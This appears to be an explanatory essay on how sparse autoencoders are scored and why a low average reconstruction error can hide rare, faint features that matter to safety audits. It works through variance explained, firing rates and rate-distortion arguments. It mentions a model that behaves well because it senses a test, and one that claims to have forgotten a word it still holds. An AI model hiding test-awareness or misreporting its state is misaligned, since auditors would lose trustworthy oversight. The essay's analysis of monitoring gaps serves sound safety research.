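# What low reconstruction error hides about rare, safety-relevant structure in activations

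## Activations, sparse autoencoders and the scores that grade them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network as it produces its answers. One of its most widely used tools for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network. An SAE represents the language model's internal numbers, called activations, as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set, then reconstructs the activations from those patterns. Researchers grade an SAE largely by how closely its reconstructions match the originals, on average, over a large amount of text.

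Some of the same researchers hope that such tools will help with safety audits, in which someone looks inside a model for deception or dangerous intent that its answers do not show. But a tool that scores well may still miss what an auditor is looking for, because that could be rare and faint, and the score is an average over ordinary text that gives such things little weight. How serious this problem is depends on what the internal numbers are and what the score compares.

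### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's working state for a token is a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. SAE researchers often take activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for the token before any processing) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its output to it. The stream therefore carries information between layers, which makes it an obvious place to look. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

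One of these numbers usually means little by itself. Much of the field works on the assumption that a meaningful property, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. For example, if a model encodes the property "this text is in French" along a direction w, then activations on French tokens contain some positive multiple of w and activations on English tokens do not. Anyone who knows w can check for French by measuring how far an activation points in that direction. In a familiar example from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

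With many features at once, the assumption becomes an equation. An activation x is roughly a weighted sum,

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is a feature's direction and each f is the strength of that feature on the present token. The sum is sparse, meaning that nearly all the f's are zero for any one token.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used small artificial networks to show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse enough to be seldom active together. This is called superposition. The smallest case, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through, has two yes-or-no features and only one number to hold them. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. A readout that takes a positive value for the first feature and a negative value for the second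 is wrong only when both are present and cancel out. If each is present on 1% of tokens, independently, that happens on one token in 10,000. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, including directions for very rare things. *Toy Models of Superposition* mentions people with a modest public presence, including several of its own authors, whom language models can give information about even though their names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

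Researchers disagree about how far this picture is true. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and some represent the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, the standard architecture of language models, but accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well over a useful range. The weak version is much harder to refute, but it gives an auditor little assurance. As Lee and colleagues point out, evidence that one feature is a direction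 does not show that another is, so finding a clean direction for sentiment does not show that deception has one too.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which concept it is trained to read. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. The experimenters trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the state of the board from the activations. Probes for "black disc or white disc" reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my disc or your disc" reached 99%, because the activations encoded the board in terms of player rather than color.

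### The autoencoder in symbols

An SAE tries to recover the sparse sum without knowing any of the features in advance. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. The columns d₁ to dₘ of D are directions that form the dictionary, and m is usually far larger than the number of dimensions of x. Each direction in the dictionary is called a latent, and it is active on a token when the corresponding entry of z is above zero.

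Many papers call these latents "features", which can cause confusion. In theory, a feature is something the language model uses, and the latents an SAE learns may not match those features.

Training minimises a loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the activity of the latents, weighted by λ. Neither term measures whether the latents are meaningful. Researchers hope that training the autoencoder to describe activations with few active latents will lead it to the model's own features, because those features make such descriptions possible.

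The main versions of the SAE differ in how they keep z sparse. A ReLU version sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the rest (an L1 penalty), which pushes small values to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a TopK version, which keeps the k largest values on each token, zeroes the rest and needs no sparsity penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a JumpReLU version, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes values below it and penalises the number of active latents.

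Unlike the other two, the L1 penalty makes an SAE's latent activations too small, because it penalizes the size of a value as well as its presence. This increases reconstruction error, so some of an SAE's error can come from directions it has found but whose activations are too weak.

In all three versions, sparsity trades off against accuracy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, for a given training method and dictionary size, fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction. Any accuracy score therefore needs a sparsity score alongside it.

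### The scores

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active per token. It equals the sum of all the latents' firing rates, where a latent's firing rate is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports an L0 below 300 for each of three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million fired at least once on a sample of ten million tokens. Dividing 300 by 12 million gives those latents an average firing rate of less than one token in 40,000, so it is normal for a latent in a large dictionary to fire rarely.

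Accuracy starts from the mean squared error, which is ‖x − x̂‖² averaged over tokens. By itself the number is hard to read, because it depends on how large the activations happen to be. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a lazy alternative that ignores the input and guesses the mean activation every time. Gao and colleagues report their errors in this form. The ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and one minus the ratio is the variance explained:

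variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

Four activations with two dimensions each are enough to work it through. Their mean is (5, 5).

| Activation | Squared distance from the mean | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 9 + 1 = 10 | (2, 5) | 1 |
| (8, 6) | 9 + 1 = 10 | (8, 5) | 1 |
| (4, 2) | 1 + 9 = 10 | (4, 3) | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 1 + 9 = 10 | (6, 7) | 1 |

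Guessing the mean, (5, 5), every time gives an average squared error of 10, which is the variance. The reconstructions have an average squared error of 1, so the FVU is 1/10 and the variance explained is 0.9, or 90%. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0 on variance explained. The maximum score is 1, but there is no minimum. An SAE that always returned (0, 0) would have an average squared error of 60 and a score of −5.

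The score also depends on how widely the activations spread. If the four activations were ten times further from their mean, the variance would rise from 10 to 1,000. With the SAE's reconstruction errors still at 1, the variance explained would rise to 99.9%.

Papers differ slightly in the formula. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in the numerator instead of the mean squared error. The two versions agree when the errors average to zero, as they do in the table. Otherwise, the variance version excludes any constant offset, so an SAE that missed every activation by the same vector would score a perfect 1.

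Scores on real models vary considerably. Templeton and colleagues report that each of their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the FVU on a set of task prompts runs from 0.06 at the first layer to 0.53 at layer 22, where the SAE leaves out more than half of the variance. Researchers call the part of the activation that an SAE leaves out, x − x̂, dark matter. Another common check puts x̂ back into the running model and measures how much the next-token loss rises. Reconstruction scores also apply to natural language autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct the activation from a written description instead of a list of latents.

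### What an auditor wants from the score

Templeton and colleagues call a feature safety-relevant if it is plausibly connected to ways AI systems may cause harm. They found latents for security flaws in code, deception, secrecy, flattery and biological weapons, among others. They also warn against reading much into the existence of such latents, since a model can have a concept of lying without lying. An auditor is concerned with a narrower kind of structure, namely information in the activations on a particular occasion that bears on whether the model is about to do harm.

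Harmful intent in a prompt is the clearest example. When a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, a latent for drugs, theft, violence and abuse contributed more than any other latent to the word "cannot" in its refusal. A monitor that could reliably detect that signal could flag a request even if the model complied.

A model's unstated belief that it is being tested is harder to observe from outside. "Belief" here means only that the activations carry the information "this is an evaluation" and that later layers can use it. A model in that state might behave well because of the test without mentioning the test in its written answer. An auditor who missed this would assume that the model behaves as well when it isn't being tested.

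Activations can also contain information that the model's output leaves out. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word. It replied that it had, although a transformer cannot forget text that is still in its context. Just before the answer, a latent for internal conflict was active. When the researchers set that latent to twice its highest normal value, the model produced the word and wrote that it could not really forget it.

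A partial account of the activations has limited use for purposes like these. Finding a latent for deception doesn't show that nothing else in the activations carries deception, which would take a complete inventory of features. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents listing every feature as the most promising way to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive. With a full list, one could make claims about all the features, for instance that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain computations. The list might also reveal "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had thought to test for. An incomplete list supports neither use unless the auditor has some idea of what is missing.

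Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, name this lack of ground truth as the basic difficulty in evaluating SAEs. Variance explained can be computed at any layer without such a list or any labels, and it gives a single number with a maximum of 100%. At 100%, x̂ equals x on every token, so the latents hold all the information in the activation. But an SAE that explains 95% of the variance does not necessarily capture about 95% of what the model represents, because variance is measured in squared distance and the formula does not count features.

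Even perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful structure. Gao and colleagues observe that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a latent for every possible activation, and that such a dictionary would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Templeton and colleagues describe their training loss as only a proxy for what they care about, and think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the model.

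Suppose that only the last of the four activations, (6, 8), comes from a prompt with harmful intent. A different SAE reconstructs the other three perfectly but returns (6, 6) for this one. Its squared errors are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so its mean squared error is 1 and its variance explained is 90%, the same as before, but all of the error is now on the one token the auditor cares about. Averages over directions can mislead in a similar way. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a dictionary can explain 99.96% of the variance overall and still miss 33% of the variance outside the single direction along which activations vary most. A high average must still rule out some failures, so what does it imply about one particular rare direction?

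## How little a rare feature adds to an average error

The definitions of variance and squared error are enough to work out how little weight an average gives to a rare feature.

Suppose that a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens. When active, it adds a vector of length a along its own direction, and otherwise it adds nothing. Suppose too that it varies independently of the rest of the activation. Its average length is then pa. On tokens where the feature is active, it differs from this average by (1 − p)a, and on the others by pa. Averaging the squares gives the feature's share of the variance:

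p × (1 − p)²a² + (1 − p) × p²a² = p(1 − p)a²

If an SAE has no latent for the feature, the best it can do is add the feature's average contribution to every reconstruction through its constant vector c. The remaining error is the feature's variance, so leaving the feature out raises the mean squared error by p(1 − p)a².

In activations with a total variance of 1, a feature with a² = 0.25 is large, since its squared length when active is a quarter of that variance. If it is active on one token in a million, leaving it out raises the mean error by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which lowers a score of 90% to 89.999975%.

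The SAE has lost the whole feature on the tokens where the feature is active. The conditional error, which averages over only those tokens, is about 0.25.

| Firing rate p | Rise in mean error, p(1 − p)a² | Conditional error, (1 − p)²a² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0225 | 0.2025 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0025 | 0.245 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00000025 | 0.25 |

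(The conditional error is lower in the top rows because the constant vector makes up for part of a common feature.)

All of this follows from the definitions if the feature occurs independently of the others. If it tends to occur with others, their latents can partly reconstruct it, so omitting it adds less error. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove a version of the result for a simplified model in which every concept has size 1 and the SAE has no constant vector. Each concept missing from the dictionary then adds exactly its firing probability to the mean squared error. They also assume that concepts are perpendicular and either fully present or absent, which they describe as a simplification rather than a claim about real activations.

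### What a low average guarantees

A low average does rule some things out. Let ε be the mean squared error over all tokens, and pick any group of tokens that makes up a fraction p of the text, such as the tokens of prompts with harmful intent. Then

ε = p × (mean error inside the group) + (1 − p) × (mean error outside it)

Squared errors are never negative, so the mean error inside the group is at most ε/p. It reaches this bound when the SAE reconstructs everything outside the group perfectly. The bound also follows from the definitions, without assumptions about independence or features.

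With ε = 0.001, or 99.9% of the variance explained, the mean error on a group that makes up a tenth of the text is at most 0.01. The reconstruction must therefore preserve most of a feature with a² = 0.25 that is active on exactly those tokens. For a group of one token in a million, the limit is 1,000 times the total variance, which is too high to constrain the reconstruction in practice.

A reconstruction can omit a feature entirely whenever p·a² is at most about ε. With ε = 0.001 and a² = 0.25, this applies to any feature that fires on fewer than about one token in 250.

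Many SAEs score far below 99.9%. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65% for theirs, which allows ε to be as high as 0.35. A feature with a² = 0.25 accounts for at most 0.0625 of the variance, which happens when it is active on half of all tokens. So at any score below 93.75%, the average error alone cannot show that the reconstruction includes such a feature, however often it fires. Many features can also be missing at once. An error of 0.001 could come from omitting 4,000 independent features of this size that each fire on one token in a million, and an error of 0.35 could come from omitting 1.4 million of them.

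These figures show only what is possible. An SAE with a mean error of 0.001 might have a small error on every token and lose nothing of interest. The dictionaries Templeton and colleagues trained contain millions of latents that fire very rarely, so SAEs do learn some rare features.

Training does push toward dropping rare features, though, because the training loss is also an average. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work this out for an idealized SAE in which each latent represents a single feature. On each token where it is active, a feature of size 1 adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, and λ, the sparsity penalty, if it has one. Giving it a latent therefore lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ), where p is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and the best dictionary of N latents covers the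 N most frequent features. If features differ in size and the penalty counts active latents, the reduction for a feature of size a becomes p(a² − λ). A latent for a large rare feature can then reduce the loss more than one for a small common feature, but if a² is below λ, adding a latent raises the loss however frequent the feature is.

One response is to train on something other than the plain average. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, argue that safety work often needs the rare concepts that average-loss training neglects. They use a "tilted" loss,

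(1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

which approaches the ordinary average as t goes to zero and the largest single loss as t grows. It separates the two SAEs from the earlier four-activation example, which had the same average: at t = 1 the tilted loss is 1 for the even errors (1, 1, 1, 1) and about 2.7 for the concentrated ones (0, 0, 0, 4).

Muhamed and colleagues tried this with 64-latent SAEs on a very small language model trained on simple stories. The tilted SAE had a lower maximum error than the ordinary one and did better on rare tokens, but its average error was slightly higher. Ranking the two by average error would have favored the SAE that was worse on rare tokens. The model is tiny and a rare token is only a rough stand-in for a rare concept, but the experiment shows that low average error and good performance on rare tokens can conflict in practice.

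### Three ways to escape a score

A feature can have little or no effect on a score because it fires rarely, is small when it fires, or does not change the output being scored. People often group these cases together as "rare features", but they need different remedies.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah notes that an SAE with 13 million features had found some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but that Claude, the model under study, could also answer questions about street intersections and knew of small coffee shops. He guesses that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times more features than the SAE had found, each correspondingly rarer. He adds that these features are less important because they are uncommon. That seems right for coffee shops, but it is less convincing for an intention to cause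 harm, because a single occurrence could matter a great deal.

A feature can be small without being rare. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two facts about a string of 32 bits. The easy one was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. Both were true half of the time, and the networks learned to output both perfectly on new strings. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for only around 5%. Since the two features are equally frequent, the whole gap comes from size, with a tenfold difference in variance corresponding to a roughly threefold difference in length.

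A reconstruction that explained 95% of the variance in that layer could leave out the hard feature completely, even though half of the network's task depends on it. In a similar case from the 2024 experiments, the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variance. The network's output for the easy feature was still perfectly accurate, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four directions.

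In these networks, features present in 10% of the examples also tended to explain less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of the difference comes from the formula, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.09 even if the feature's size stays the same. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that networks learn common features earlier and represent them more strongly as a result. The bias toward easy features isn't universal, since some image networks represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn. But the results show that a feature's variance doesn't measure its importance to the network. The researchers warn that SAEs, which are also trained on squared error, may miss features that matter to the computation.

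A feature's size here is relative to the total variance, so one direction with enormous variance makes every other feature small. This is how the dictionary Delisle and Tan describe could score so well on reconstruction and still miss so much.

Scores based on behavior can also miss a rare feature. Variance explained counts every direction whether or not the model uses it, but the rise in next-token loss measures only damage that affects the next-token prediction. In the two-feature network, the researchers could reverse every answer about the hard feature by shifting activations along its direction, and no answer about the easy feature changed unless the shift was extremely large. Testing only the easy answers would have revealed no damage. In a language model, information such as "this is an evaluation" might likewise not help predict the next word of an encyclopedia article. Deleting it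 would then not raise the loss on encyclopedia text, even if it governed how the model behaved when given a dangerous task.

### Rare in the test text, common in use

A feature's firing rate p depends on the text it is measured on. Suppose a feature with a² = 0.25 fires on one token in a million in web text and one in a hundred in a chatbot's conversations. It contributes about 10,000 times as much to the variance in the conversations as in the web text, even though the model and the dictionary are the same.

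Refusal is a real feature that seems to behave like this. Chatbots regularly refuse harmful requests, but web pages seldom contain an instruction followed by a refusal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on activations of the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One learned from the Pile, a large general collection of text, and the other from a million real chatbot conversations. As a reference, the researchers used the "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

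The Pile SAE explained 80.8% of the variance on the Pile. On chat data it explained 75.4%, against 81.2% for the chat SAE, and on a measure based on the model's loss the two were closer, at 95.1% and 96.2% respectively. The difference on refusal was much larger. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE. Removing that latent's direction from the model also bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

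The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile to be worth one of the SAE's latents, though they did not measure how often the feature fires there. They tested one small model, with one SAE per dataset, so the size of the effect may differ in other models and SAEs. The lower score on chat data was some warning of a problem, but you could not tell from a six-point drop that the problem was with refusal.

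When p = 0, the limit ε/p no longer exists, so a low average error implies nothing about kinds of text missing from the sample. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes such a failure in another method, which divides the space of activations into many regions and fits a simple model to each. When an activation comes from a rare or unfamiliar region, the method may assign it to the nearest modeled region even if none fits well, and the error is then high.

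### Does a good average mean that nothing important is missing?

The argument that it does can be put like this:

1. On the test text, the mean error is ε.
2. Leaving out a feature raises the mean error by p(1 − p)a².
3. Every feature that matters for safety has a p(1 − p)a² greater than ε on that text.
4. **Therefore** no feature that matters for safety is wholly missing.

The argument is valid, but premise 3 fails. Premise 1 is a measurement, and premise 2 follows from the definitions when features are independent. Premise 3 requires important features to be frequent and large, and nothing in the definitions connects importance to frequency or size. It is false as a general claim about features that matter to a network, since the parity of four bits was half of one network's task but made up a twentieth of its variance. Nobody has established it for safety-relevant features in language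 models, and the refusal result is some evidence against it. Even if premise 3 were true, the conclusion would only rule out losing a feature completely, and an SAE could still reconstruct the feature too faintly for an auditor to notice.

Safety-relevant features may be large and frequent, in which case missing them would noticeably raise the average error. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that a substantial fraction of latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. A belief about being tested might also persist through a whole conversation rather than appear at a single word. If such a feature fired on 10% of tokens with a² = 0.25, any SAE that explained more than 97.75% of the variance would have to capture at least part of it.

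The formula p(1 − p)a² is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a feature active on 99.9% of tokens adds as little variance as one active on 0.1%. If an auditor scored an SAE only on transcripts of safety tests, and the model represented every one of them as a test, the feature "this is an evaluation" would be constant. The SAE could then reproduce it perfectly through the vector c without any latent for it, and the auditor would see an excellent score and no sign of the feature.

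To use the reply, someone would have to measure the feature's firing rate and its size relative to the total variance, both on the text that produced the score, and compare p(1 − p)a² with ε. This requires examples labeled for whether the feature is active, and an auditor who has them can compute the conditional error directly instead of inferring it from the average. These measurements are not available for a feature that nobody has thought to label. The true distribution of feature frequencies is also unknown, which is partly why Michaud and colleagues could not settle how real SAEs divide up their latents.

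## What rate-distortion theory predicts will be dropped

An SAE can leave out a rare feature with almost no effect on its average reconstruction error, but we can't tell from this which features a good compressor would leave out. For an ideal compressor, we can answer that question with rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded. The theory gives the least information needed to reconstruct a signal to a given accuracy. The answer depends heavily on how we measure accuracy, and only part of it applies to SAEs.

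### Shannon's function

Picture a sender who observes a signal x and sends a description of it to a receiver, who produces a reconstruction x̂. The rate is the average length of the description in bits, and the distortion is the average error. Shannon's rate-distortion function gives the lowest possible rate for each distortion D:

R(D) = the minimum of I(x; x̂) over all ways of producing x̂ from x with an average distortion of at most D

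Here I(x; x̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that x̂ reveals about x. No compression method can achieve distortion D with fewer than R(D) bits per sample.

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, use a simple case in which the signal is a yes-or-no fact. If the answer is "yes" on a fraction p of samples, with p at most one half, and the distortion is the fraction of wrong answers, then

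R(D) = H(p) − H(D) when D is below p, and 0 otherwise

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to report the fact without error. For a fact that is true one time in ten, perfect accuracy takes about 0.47 bits per sample and a 5% error rate takes about 0.18. An error rate of 10% takes no bits at all, because the receiver can answer "no" every time. If the fact is whether a prompt has harmful intent, this receiver is 90% accurate and has never caught a harmful prompt.

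### Reverse water-filling

Rate-distortion theory usually models a list of numbers, such as an activation vector, as independent Gaussian components. Describing one component of variance σ² with mean squared error D takes ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits, so each extra bit divides the error by four.

With several components and a limit on their total error, the sender has to decide how to divide the bits. One more bit removes three quarters of a component's remaining error, so it reduces the total most when it goes to the component with the largest remaining error. Repeating this brings the largest errors down to a common value θ, called the water level. A component whose variance is above θ gets ½ log₂(σ²/θ) bits and ends with error θ. A component whose variance is at or below θ gets no bits, so its error is its whole variance. This rule is called reverse water-filling.

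With four components and a water level of 0.25, it gives the following:

| Variance | Bits | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Total: 5.26 | 3 | 0.76 |

The variance explained is 1 − 0.76/5.26, or about 85.6%. No 3-bit code can explain more, but this one carries no information about two of the four components. A fourth bit would reduce the error by 0.1875 if the sender used it on any of the first three components, but by only 0.0075 on the last.

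The same thing happens with real data from language models. *SPECTRA* (2026) applies reverse water-filling to the attention keys of Llama-3.1-8B, which are vectors the model stores for earlier tokens to look back at. At an average of one bit per dimension, the groups of dimensions with the least variance get no bits, leaving about 768 of the original 1,024 dimensions. More components drop out as the water level rises further. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) notes that at high distortion only the component with the largest variance gets any bits.

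### The measure of error decides what survives

Suppose errors in the last component, with variance 0.01, now count 1,000 times as much as errors of the same size in the other components. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) shows that weighting errors is equivalent to rescaling the signal and then using ordinary squared error, and credits Sakrison's 1968 work for the extension to weighted errors. The last component therefore behaves as if its variance were 10. At the same water level of 0.25, it gets ½ log₂(10/0.25), or about 2.7 bits, more than any other component. Its error falls to 0.00025 in the original units, so the code now preserves 97.5% of its variance.

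This barely changes the ordinary score, variance explained, which rises from 85.6% to 85.7% even though the code grows from 3 bits to almost 5.7. A sender who used those 5.7 bits to minimize plain squared error would reach 95.6% and still allocate no bits to the last component. Anyone choosing between these two 5.7-bit codes by variance explained would pick the one that discards that component.

*Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks* (2026) derives that a weight w changes the rate of a component that already gets bits by ½ log₂ w. A component below the water level gets no bits unless the weight is large enough to raise its weighted variance above that level. In the example, any weight up to 25 would leave the last component with no bits.

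One could also set a separate error limit for each component, as in *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026). If the components are independent, one bit is enough to keep three quarters of the last component's variance. The code omitted that component only because meeting the limit on total error didn't require it.

A more radical change is to replace distance with the loss of information about a chosen target variable. This is the information bottleneck, which *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents as a form of rate-distortion theory. If the target is whether a prompt has harmful intent, a good code preserves what bears on that question and can discard nearly everything else. If the target is the model's next token, the code preserves what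 helps predict it. Either way, someone has to choose the target first, and an auditor searching for unknown dangers cannot do that.

### A precedent in image compression

Engineers faced a version of this problem in image compression long before SAEs. Chen and Khisti (2026) explain in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* that minimizing distortion at low bit rates often produces images that are too smooth or blurry. Fine detail has little variance, so it falls below the water level and gets no bits.

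Blau and Michaeli add a third quantity to rate and distortion: perceptual quality, defined by how closely the distribution of reconstructed images matches that of real ones. Requiring a close match generally raises the rate or the distortion, and they conclude that comparing compression methods by rate and distortion alone can be misleading. They also prove that perfect perceptual quality never requires more than doubling the mean squared error at a given rate. The requirement also changes which parts of the signal the code describes. Chen and Khisti report that for Gaussian signals, once the perceptual constraint has any effect, every component gets some bits, however small its variance.

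Borrowing this remedy for interpretability would be a mistake, because a decoder that ignored its input and produced random real images would have perfect perceptual quality by this definition. In the yes-or-no example, a receiver with no information could match the true frequencies by answering "yes" at random one time in ten. It would be wrong 18% of the time instead of 10%, and no better at finding harmful prompts. Image compression does show that even the best possible rate-distortion curve can leave out a property, which then has to be measured separately.

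### Where the Gaussian picture does not fit

An ideal code would treat a sparse feature differently from a Gaussian component, because the feature is zero on almost every token and may be large on the rest, while a Gaussian component varies a little on every sample.

*On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences* (Chang, 2009) studies signals that are zero except on a fraction p of samples, where they take a Gaussian value. A code for such a signal can record where it is nonzero, which takes H(p) bits per sample, and then describe only the nonzero values. Chang proves that when p and the permitted error are both small, no other code can do much better. A Gaussian signal needs more bits than any other signal with the same variance, so water-filling, which assumes Gaussian signals, overstates the number of bits sparse features need.

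For small p, H(p) is close to p log₂(e/p). Dividing by p gives the number of bits needed per occurrence, about log₂(e/p). This is about 8 bits for an event that happens on one token in a hundred, and 21 bits for one that happens on one in a million. The second event is 10,000 times rarer but needs less than three times as many bits per occurrence.

The difference can change whether a code keeps a rare feature. For example, if activations have 1,000 ordinary components and a total variance of 1, an ideal code can explain 90% of that variance by leaving an error of 0.0001 in each component. An additional feature with a² = 0.25 that has its own direction and is active on one token in a million has a variance of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. This is far below the water level of 0.0001, so the Gaussian rule assigns it no bits.

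An ideal code for sparse signals would keep this feature, even though the average error can be low without it. When the feature is active, the code needs about 21 bits to indicate this and about 6 more to give its strength accurately. Those 27 bits remove nearly all of an error of 0.25, while using them on the ordinary components would remove less than 0.004.

*Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) considers signals in which each sample comes from one of several Gaussians. It shows that when the receiver is told which Gaussian a sample came from, water-filling applies within each Gaussian, with one water level shared by all of them. A direction gets bits if its variance within its Gaussian is above that level, however rare the Gaussian is.

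So the Gaussian model supports only a limited prediction about SAEs. They will tend to drop features that are small whenever they occur, just as low-variance components are dropped in the Gaussian model. Whether SAEs also drop rare but large features depends on how far they fall short of an ideal code.

### Sparsity, width and training signal

Mencattini and colleagues describe an SAE as a sender and receiver that already share the dictionary. The sender transmits the latents' values, and the receiver adds up the corresponding directions. They measure distortion by mean squared error and rate by L0 instead of bits.

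An SAE trained with a penalty of λ for each active latent then trades rate against distortion. Once a feature has its own latent, activating that latent lowers the loss whenever the feature's squared activation, a², exceeds λ, however rare the feature is. In the JumpReLU SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the ideal threshold for a feature perpendicular to everything else would therefore be √λ. TopK SAEs have no λ, but they too choose which latents to activate by comparing only values on the current token.

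In one respect, the penalty discourages rare features less than an ideal code would. It adds the same λ for each active latent, however rarely that latent is active, while an ideal code uses 8 bits per event for events that occur on one token in a hundred and 21 bits for those that occur on one in a million.

Rarity starts to matter when the dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features. The best dictionary then fills its slots in order of the average saving, p(a² − λ). With λ = 0.01, compare two features:

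| Feature | Firing rate p | a² | Saving when active, a² − λ | Average saving, p(a² − λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and large | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.00000024 |
| Common and small | 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The best dictionary includes both the common and the rare feature if it has room. If only one slot is left, it includes the common feature, which reduces average reconstruction error about 400 times as much as the rare one.

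Rare features are also harder to learn during training, because a latent can learn a feature only from tokens on which the feature occurs. In 500 million tokens of training text, the common feature is active about five million times and the rare one about 500 times. Even a dictionary with an unused latent might not learn the rare feature.

Latents are even scarcer if one feature can usefully occupy many of them. Michaud and colleagues analyze this case assuming that feature frequencies and the benefit of extra latents both follow power laws. The best number of latents for a feature is then proportional to p^(1/(1+β)), where p is the feature's frequency and β measures how quickly the error falls as the feature gets more latents. If frequencies fall off steeply enough, the number of features found grows more slowly than the dictionary. With one plausible-looking choice of exponents (α = 1 for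 the frequencies and β = 0.5), a dictionary ten times larger finds only about 5.6 times as many features.

Trained SAEs can favor common clusters even more than this. In an experiment in *Position* (2025) on data with a very steep distribution of cluster frequencies, each cluster's share of the dictionary was roughly proportional to p^1.26. A cluster ten times rarer got about 1/18 as much of the dictionary, compared with about 1/5 in the idealized example, and the SAEs represented most clusters poorly. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but in both, rare structure gets a smaller share because the dictionary is finite. On this evidence, limited width and scarce training examples harm rare features more than the sparsity requirement does.

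### Counting bits instead of latents

L0 is a crude measure of rate, since it ignores the work of saying which latents are active. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose measuring description length in bits. If each active latent's value takes B bits and the dictionary has m latents, the description of one activation takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ m) bits

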